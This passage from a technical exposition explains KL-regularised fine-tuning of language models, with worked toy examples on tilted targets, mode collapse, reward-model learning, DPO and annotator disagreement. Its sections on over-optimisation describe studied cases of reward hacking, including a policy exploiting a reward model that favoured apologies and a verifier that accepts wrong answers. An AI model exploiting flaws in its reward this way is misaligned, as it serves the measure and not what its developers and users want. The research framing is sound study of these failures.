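| Distribution | A, B, C, D | Expected reward | KL from base model | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.5 |
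|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500, 0.300, 0.150, 0.050 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Target for β = 1 | 0.282, 0.460, 0.230, 0.028 | 0.690 | 0.117 | **0.573** | 0.631 |
| Target for β = 0.5 | 0.129, 0.572, 0.286, 0.013 | 0.858 | 0.362 | 0.497 | **0.677** |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0, 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1 | 0.799 | 0.201 | 0.601 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.398 |

Always writing B earns the full reward but scores below the untrained base model at both settings. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the base model's distribution conditioned on success. Among all distributions that earn the full reward, this one is closest to the base model.

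### How the reward and the reference share control

Dividing one target probability by another removes the constant $Z_\beta$:

$$\frac{p_\beta(y)}{p_\beta(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta}$$

B and C have the same reward, so B stays exactly twice as likely as C at every value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between these two right answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that much of the loss of diversity lies in the target itself. If the reference model gives one correct answer much more probability than another with the same reward, the target does too. When rewards differ even slightly, the exponential magnifies the difference. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.01 changes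 the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference model until all good responses have the same probability in the target distribution. On the toy prompt with $\beta = 1$, raising C's reward from 1 to $1 + \log 2 \approx 1.69$ makes it as likely as B. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

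The value of $\beta$ means little by itself, because the target's success rate also depends on the base model. For rewards of 0 or 1, Dymetman derives the setting that gives a chosen success rate $m$ when the base model succeeds with probability $s$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{m}{1-m} + \log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

For the target distribution to succeed 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, or about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. For the toy model, where $s = 0.45$, $\beta$ must be 0.42.

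Tilts can also be applied in steps. If the target for $\beta = 1$ becomes the new reference model and training repeats with $\beta = 1$, the second target is the one for $\beta = 0.5$ from the original base. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to connect SFT with the reinforcement learning that follows it. It assigns the demonstrated token a reward of 1 and every other token a reward of 0. SFT on a single demonstration is then an infinitely strong tilt, which removes every alternative. A finite tilt keeps the alternatives in their original proportions to one another, and reinforcement learning does the rest of the tilting.

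A seven-billion-parameter model started this way averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks after reinforcement learning, compared with 55.1% when it started from standard SFT and underwent the same reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the strength of the tilt instead of calculating it from the later stage, so the result is better evidence for softer SFT targets than for the exact division of work between stages.

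### The Bayesian reading

The tilted distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which responses are wanted. They introduce an event $O$, "the response is optimal", with probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ given response $y$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the reward must not be positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this and leaves the target unchanged.

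On the toy prompt, subtracting 1 from each reward gives −1 for A and D and 0 for B and C. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is 0.368 for A and D and 1 for B and C. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.184, 0.300, 0.150 and 0.018 for A, B, C and D, which sum to 0.652. Dividing by this sum gives 0.282, 0.460, 0.230 and 0.028, the same target as before.

For real prompts, nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses. Variational inference avoids it by searching a manageable family of distributions, here the distributions a neural network can express, for one close to the posterior. The search maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. With $\beta = 1$, the bound is

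$$\log p(O) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is exactly the RLHF objective. In the toy case, $\log p(O) = \log 0.652 = -0.427$, and the right-hand side is −0.550 for the base model. The gap of 0.123 is the reverse KL from the base model to the posterior, and the goal of training is to close it.

This reading explains why the penalty is a KL divergence to an earlier model. However, the evidence $O$ is unusual because nobody observes it. The developer sets how strongly the reward counts by choosing $\beta$, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their account gives little guidance on such choices.

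### Choosing a target and approximating it

More practically, Korbak, Perez and Buckley separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. The target can be something other than an exponentiated reward. For a chatbot that must never swear, a developer can set the probability of every response containing a swear word to zero and keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The developer can also approximate the target without training, by sampling from the original model and discarding responses until one is acceptable.

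Best-of-$n$ sampling, another such method, draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the toy prompt with $n = 2$ and random tie-breaking, the probabilities are 0.275, 0.465, 0.233 and 0.028, which is exactly the tilted target for $\beta = 0.965$. With more varied rewards, the match is usually approximate. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the KL per token between the two distributions goes to zero for long responses. Their proof assumes that each token depends on a limited context and that the reward is a sum of local scores. It also lets $n$ grow exponentially with response length, so using the method in place of training usually takes a lot of compute.

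Separating the two steps helps diagnose a model that behaves badly, because either the target was wrong or the model did not reach it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a case where the target is wrong because a check accepts wrong answers. The KL penalty does not prevent this, since it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. If the check on the toy prompt wrongly accepted D, the target would raise D's probability by the same factor as B's and C's, and D would remain uncommon only because it started out uncommon.

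### Does the penalty or the reward explain the success?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They support this with a double dissociation: maximising reward without minimising KL makes the model degenerate, while minimising KL without maximising reward works well, as in generative distributional control, which minimises a forward KL to a chosen target. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) states the formal part of this view, that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

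Bai and colleagues found that expected reward during RLHF rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, an observation the 2022 paper left unexplained. Tilted distributions close to the reference model follow such a rule, with a gain in expected reward of about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward under the reference model. For the toy target with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a gain of 0.241, and the true gain is 0.240. But a model in training generally does not match any of these targets, so the formula does not explain why the rule held throughout the runs.

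Recent practice with verifiable rewards is a harder test of the argument, because many developers have weakened or dropped the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, follows other recent work in setting $\beta$ to zero. Advocates of this choice consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. If the penalty explained all of the success, these models should fail.

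Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, compared training with and without a KL penalty on theorem proving. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof, and tested it on 200 others. They used a version of GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is. Without a penalty, pass@1 rose from 55.3% to 70.0%, but pass@256 fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, pass@1 reached only 60.7%, while pass@256 was 87.0%.

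Reward maximisation alone therefore improved accuracy a great deal, which the double dissociation does not predict. But the model lost variety, and on one problem the researchers examined, the version trained without a penalty wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The argument explains why models keep their variety better than it explains why they improve. The run also lasted only 200 updates and started from a capable model, so it provides little evidence about the true optimum of the unpenalised objective. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of training often has the same result, with better single attempts and worse repeated ones.

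The penalised run also shows that a model can end up far from its target. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives the target a success rate above 99.9% on any problem that the original model solves one time in ten, but the trained model averages only 60.7% on the test problems. Limited training and imperfect generalisation to new problems are more likely explanations than a fault in the target.

Strengthening the penalty only partly prevents the loss of variety. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL between the trained model and the reference. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the model still gave too little probability to responses the reference could produce. Very strong penalties brought the two divergences together, but they also suppressed useful exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level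 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect this trade-off: the expected-reward objective creates the pressure towards collapse, and the penalty only opposes it.

### Forward and reverse fits to the same target

Both directions of KL have the same optimum if the model can represent the target exactly, but the choice of direction matters if it cannot. Suppose a restricted model builds each toy reply from two independent binary choices, with A as 00, B as 01, C as 10 and D as 11. Let the target be the base model's distribution over successful replies, which gives B probability 2/3 and C probability 1/3. Because the two choices are independent, a model that gives both B and C positive probability must also give A and D positive probability.

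The forward KL fit matches the frequency of each choice separately. The first choice is 0 two thirds of the time, and the second is 1 two thirds of the time. This gives B a probability of 4/9, C 1/9, and A and D 2/9 each. The model can produce both correct replies but is wrong 44% of the time. The reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives A or D a nonzero probability, so the best fit always writes B, which avoids mistakes but never produces C.

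Ordinary language models give every response a nonzero probability, so their reverse KL to this target is always infinite. In practice, the target of reinforcement learning is a tilted distribution with a small positive $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best reverse fit in the restricted toy model still writes B more than 99.9% of the time.

Dymetman computed a larger example exactly. It has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are correct. The trained model sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it cannot check whether the last token matches the first. The base model is correct about 35% of the time, and the best forward fit to its correct sequences raises that only to 39%. With reinforcement learning and a very small $\beta$, the model is correct nearly 100% of the time, but it writes a single sequence 99.6% of the time.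 At $\beta = 0.2$, it still puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout.

Dymetman found that an unrestricted model, which can represent the target, also collapses if training starts from the base model with a very small $\beta$. Starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduces the problem. So some of the collapse comes from the path of optimisation, even when the model can represent the target.

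Distributional control methods let developers choose the direction of the KL divergence. They sample from the current model and weight each response by a function of $p(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the target probability divided by the model's. Suppose the model has drifted during training to writing B 90% of the time and C 5%. Under the forward KL, B has a weight of $0.667/0.9 = 0.74$ and C has a weight of $0.333/0.05 = 6.7$, so each sample of C counts nine times as much, whereas an ordinary reward of 1 would count them equally. Kruszewski and colleagues raise the ratio to the power $1 - \alpha$. The method is then a forward KL fit at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches ordinary reward maximisation as $\alpha$ nears 1. They also cap the weights, because very large weights on rare responses make training unstable.

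On the same Lean problems, the forward KL fit reached 61.8% on pass@1 and 88.0% on pass@256. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.999 gave 71.7% and 81.5%, close to GRPO without a penalty, and setting it to 0.96 gave 69.6% and 86.0%, nearly the best accuracy with almost all of the original coverage. Each test problem accounts for half a percentage point of pass@256, so the forward KL fit solved only three more problems than the starting model, while GRPO solved eleven fewer. All these versions had the same target, the successes of the starting model, so the target cannot explain the differences between them. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target and Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence, but the two explanations are compatible. A narrow target produces a narrow model under either divergence, and when the target is varied, how much of that variety the model keeps depends on the approximation.

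Replacing the KL penalty with a forward KL to the reference model defines a new target, rather than a forward KL fit to the tilted target. In the new target, each probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, with $\lambda$ chosen to make the total 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this target can also give one strategy nearly all the probability. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other by at least $\Delta$, the others together receive at most $\beta/\Delta$ times their reference probability. Their share shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, which is slower than the exponential decrease under the usual penalty.

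*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted target but fits the model to it by minimizing the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the target, which nobody can sample directly, so the method uses samples from the reference model and gives each the weight $p_\beta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z_\beta$. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, A and D each get a weight of 0.56, and B and C each get 1.53. Reinforcement learning then becomes SFT on a fixed, weighted dataset. The paper proves that the two KL directions share an optimum when the model can represent the target, and that they nearly agree when the model is close to the target.

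Mu and colleagues tested DRIFT on problems where a model gets up to five attempts and is told only that its last answer was wrong. Across six benchmarks, a three-billion-parameter model solved 60.5% of problems after training with DRIFT, compared with 60.2% after online reinforcement learning and 46.4% before training. An eight-billion-parameter model did slightly better with online reinforcement learning, solving 56.1% compared with 55.6% for DRIFT. DRIFT took much less computing time because it generated its training responses only once.

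The comparison changes both the divergence and the source of samples, and DRIFT departs from the derivation by training only on the last attempt in each exchange. Still, the comparison shows that the fit that needs less compute can do about as well on short tasks with a reliable check. The main limitation of this fit is that weighting cannot reinforce a solution the reference model never sampled.

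## The reward model as a second learning problem inside RLHF

The derivation of the tilted target assumed that the reward was known. When no automatic check can provide the reward, developers have to estimate it from human comparisons of responses. The reward model's parameters, $\phi$, and the language model's parameters, $\theta$, are trained on different losses, so RLHF as a whole doesn't minimise any single loss. Errors in the reward model change the target used to train the language model.

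### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to turn choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. On the toy prompt, B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0, so people should choose B over A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Between B and C they should be evenly split. The reward model minimises the average negative log-probability of the observed choices,

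$$L_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out, this is again a forward KL fit to data. The model just predicts a choice instead of a text.

Suppose the reward model initially scores every reply 0, and one person chooses B over A. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. The gradient is −0.5 for B's score and +0.5 for A's, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves B to 0.5 and A to −0.5. The predicted probability rises to 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.313. More steps on the same comparison would widen the gap without limit. If ten people compare the pair and seven choose B, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$.

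Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Scores of −0.5 and 0.5 predict the same choices as scores of 99.5 and 100.5, and adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, notes that the optimal policy doesn't change either, because the added term cancels when the target is normalised. But scores for different prompts are not comparable, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another.

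The size of the learned reward gaps depends on how consistently annotators choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that give each annotator a reliability $b$ and set the probability of a choice to $\sigma(b\,(r - r'))$. A fit that ignores $b$ recovers $b\,r$ instead of $r$. If every annotator has a reliability of 0.5, the learned gap between B and A is 0.5 instead of 1. Halving the gap has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, so the target for $\beta = 1$ is correct 57% of the time instead of 69%.

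### When the learned reward is wrong

Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a 2 instead of its true reward of 0. The table shows the exact targets that result.

| Penalty | D's probability | Learned reward | True reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| β = 0.87 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
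| β = 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 2.25 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at $\beta = 0.87$ and then falls below the base model's. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Every row is already the optimum for its setting, so a better optimiser would not help.

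Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the small models and scored the results with the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

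$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

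They also showed that random error alone could not explain the decline. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high learned reward would still raise the true reward, only more slowly than expected. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring responses, as with D. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the language model kept producing them until training collapsed.

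The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score used as the reward kept rising, to 72%.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

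$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of $n$ responses has a reward about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Moving a KL distance of $K$ from the initial model is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can't support a choice among many more than that. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ therefore limits $n$, so a developer should let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$.

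Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, with 600 million parameters, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain, although its advantage was clearer with larger reward models. With noisy labels, the fits explained about 95 to 96%. The experiments applied best-of-$n$ sampling and exact tilting to responses generated in advance, without human labels or reinforcement learning.

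If the law holds, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%. This assumes that developers collect the comparisons in advance, without knowing which responses the trained model will tend to produce.

### Two problems that depend on each other

In the toy case, a reward model could easily be wrong about D because D is rare. If the base model generates both replies in each pair, only 9.5% of the pairs compare D with something else. After the language model is trained against the faulty reward with $\beta = 0.5$, 49% of its pairs would do so, and new comparisons would soon expose the mistake. The comparisons needed to make the reward model accurate therefore depend on the language model trained against it.

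To write this down, let $L(\phi; q)$ be the reward model's loss when a model $q$ generates the responses that people compare, and let $J(\pi, \phi)$ be the penalised RLHF objective with reward $r_\phi$. The usual procedure is

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi L(\phi;\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \hat\phi)$$

The nested, or bilevel, version measures the reward model on the responses of the policy it produces:

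$$\min_\phi\; L(\phi;\, \pi^*_\phi) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi^*_\phi = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \phi)$$

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, introduced a formulation of this kind and tested it on simulated robots. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, applied it to language models. In the nested problem, $\phi$ affects the loss in two ways. It changes the score of each response, and it changes which responses people see. The gradient therefore has two terms, and the usual procedure leaves out the second:

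$$\nabla_\phi L = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \ell_\phi\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\phi\, \nabla_\phi \log\big(\pi^*_\phi(y)\,\pi^*_\phi(y')\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell_\phi$ is the loss on one comparison. Collecting new comparisons and retraining does not restore the missing term, because each round still treats its data as fixed.

The nested loss is useful for identifying the ignored dependence, but it is a questionable objective to minimise. It is low when choices are easy to predict, and people choose more predictably between a good reply and a bad one than between two good ones. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the reward model puts B and C about 0.84 above A and D, although the true gap is 1, because the smaller gap keeps more bad replies in the comparisons.

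Developers mostly handle this dependence by repeating the two steps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but persisted through the fourth, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the language model from the SFT model each round was safest, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

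Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, nest the problems the other way round. The language model moves first, and the reward model then adapts to the responses it generates. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the reward model that results from training on those responses, the full gradient of the language model's objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

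Ordinary iterated RLHF uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the current responses will change the reward model when it is retrained. In a simplified case with accurate labels, this term lowers the reward for responses that the reward model currently overrates, since retraining would correct their scores. But in general it also favours responses that push the reward model towards higher scores, so whether it helps depends on the quality of the labels.

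Gauthier and colleagues tested an approximation of this term on a language model with one billion parameters. A judge model preferred the resulting answers to those from standard iterated RLHF 63.2% of the time, excluding ties. That version calculated the correction from the true preferences, which a developer could not do in practice. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 54.6% of the time.

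### DPO: preference learning as one likelihood problem

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model. It reuses the expression for the reward from the derivation of the tilted target, with that target now written as the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function therefore corresponds to an optimal policy, and one can read the reward off that policy up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, in which the incomputable $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the difference into the likelihood and replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

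$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The toy target for $\beta = 1$ confirms the inversion. It raises the probability of B from 0.300 to 0.460 and lowers that of A from 0.500 to 0.282. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.427 for B and −0.573 for A, and they differ by exactly 1, the true difference in reward.

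DPO thus fits the language model to human choices by maximum likelihood, using a fixed dataset and no sampling during training. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite choice. This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It falls to 0.27 when the model's reward for the preferred response is higher than for the other by 1, and rises to 0.73 when it is lower by 1.

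The loss constrains only the responses that people compared. If all comparisons are between A and B, the loss determines the ratio of their probabilities but allows the model to give D any probability. Removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The win rates followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

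Ding and colleagues use the inversion to express the reward in terms of the policy, which reduces the nested problem to a single level. The loss is then the DPO loss on pairs that the current model generates. Its gradient is the usual DPO gradient plus a term for how $\theta$ affects which pairs appear. New pairs need new preference labels, so this version cannot rely on a fixed dataset as DPO does.

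### Why a reward model still helps

Swamy and colleagues ask when the two-step procedure and direct likelihood fitting have the same optimum. They prove that RLHF and DPO agree under three conditions:

- the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions;
- each optimisation reaches its optimum;
- the language model can represent the optimal distributions.

The proof is essentially a change of variables. Maximum likelihood selects the same reward function whether one writes it as a separate network or as a ratio of policies. The reinforcement learning step then converts that reward function into the corresponding policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses.

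This makes the success of RLHF puzzling. The reward model learns about human preferences only from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling from the language model adds none either. Yet Swamy and colleagues found a clear advantage for training with a reward model, even after removing most other differences. They trained models to summarise text, starting from the same SFT model and using the same comparisons. They trained some with ordinary DPO. For the others, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and worst, a method called online DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

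They considered several existing explanations and found evidence that none was sufficient.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| Offline DPO controls the distance from the reference model less well | Both methods used the same regulariser, and the gap remained |
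| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved an offline DPO model when all comparisons came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They are also better at predicting choices between familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

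Their own explanation is that judging is often easier than generating. To judge a route through a maze, one only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To generate one, a model has to choose the right direction at every junction. DPO expresses the reward as a sum over tokens, and each term depends on how good the possible continuations are, so DPO has to learn the harder function directly. A separate reward model can learn the simple rule from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well by that rule. The two-step procedure therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, rather than among all policies as DPO does. The first condition of the theorem still holds, since both networks could express the same functions, but limited data leads them to different ones.

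If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. The first was writing two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. The second task used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one. A model has to know the human summary to judge by this measure, and it could then simply copy that summary. Online DPO brought no improvement here, although further offline DPO brought a little. Reward models much smaller than the language model were about as good at picking summaries as larger ones, which suggests that judging ordinary summaries is simple.

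The ROUGE-L result also has a less specific explanation. A reward model can hardly predict the wording of a human summary it has never seen, and a poor reward model would not help, regardless of the relative difficulty of the two tasks. The experiments also cover only summarisation. They show fairly convincingly that the benefit depends on how easily a reward model can learn the task, but they are weaker evidence that the restricted search causes the benefit.

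*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) found a similar advantage in a setting where a simulator kept supplying new choices during training. Updating a reward model alongside the language model worked much better than the best method the researchers could find without one. Because new feedback arrived throughout training, the argument that the reward model adds no information applies only to how well each method used the feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude from the theoretical literature that a separate reward model works better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong. DPO is most attractive when the language model can represent the preferences well.

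### Disagreement among annotators

This all assumes that the comparisons reflect one reward function. Real comparisons come from many people, who may want different things. Suppose three people rank replies X, Y and Z. One prefers X to Y to Z, another Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No reward function fits these majorities, because X would have to score higher than itself. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. More data from the same people would not improve it. Swamy and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model in their theorems but acknowledge that it is unreasonable for data pooled across annotators.

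A reward function can also fit the data perfectly and still misrepresent the annotators' preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose B over C, and 40% always choose C. The fitted gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, the same as if every annotator slightly preferred B. The tilted target magnifies the majority's preference. If the base model writes B twice as often as C, B is three times as likely as C under the target when $\beta = 1$, and 115 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. If each annotator had instead demonstrated their favourite reply, the SFT target would have had B and C in a ratio of 60 to 40.

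Some of this comes from the objective rather than the data. Liu, Shi and Sun describe an alternative from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that does not assume a common reward. Its simplest form scores a response by the probability that people prefer it to one from the reference model. This score exists even when majority preferences form a cycle, and it cannot exceed 1. If the reference model produces only B and C, in a ratio of two to one, B scores 0.53 and C scores 0.43. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target then produces B about five times as often as C, so the majority's answer still gains but the minority's does not nearly disappear.

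Other methods estimate a separate reward for each annotator or group, using information such as their background. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate, which could be an average reward, one for each group, one for each person, or a compromise acceptable under all of them. Two developers with the same comparisons could choose differently and train their models towards different targets.

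## Reinforcement learning as weighted maximum likelihood

SFT raises the log-probability of responses from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from the model being trained, and raises or lowers their log-probabilities by amounts that depend on the reward. Both updates therefore consist of a weight times the gradient of a log-probability. This common form makes the algorithms easy to compare, but algorithms that share it can still optimize different objectives.

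### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$. To estimate this gradient from samples, one has to rewrite the sum as an average. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

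$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates it by sampling responses from the model and averaging the term in brackets. The SFT step is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which has a weight of 1 in place of the reward and draws its samples from the data.

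In the toy model with one adjustable score per reply, the policy gradient for the score of reply $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - p)$, where $p = 0.45$ is the probability of success. The gradients are −0.225 for A, 0.165 for B, 0.083 for C and −0.023 for D. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the success probability from 0.45 to 0.54. B's gradient is twice C's, although both earn the same reward, because the model generates B twice as often.

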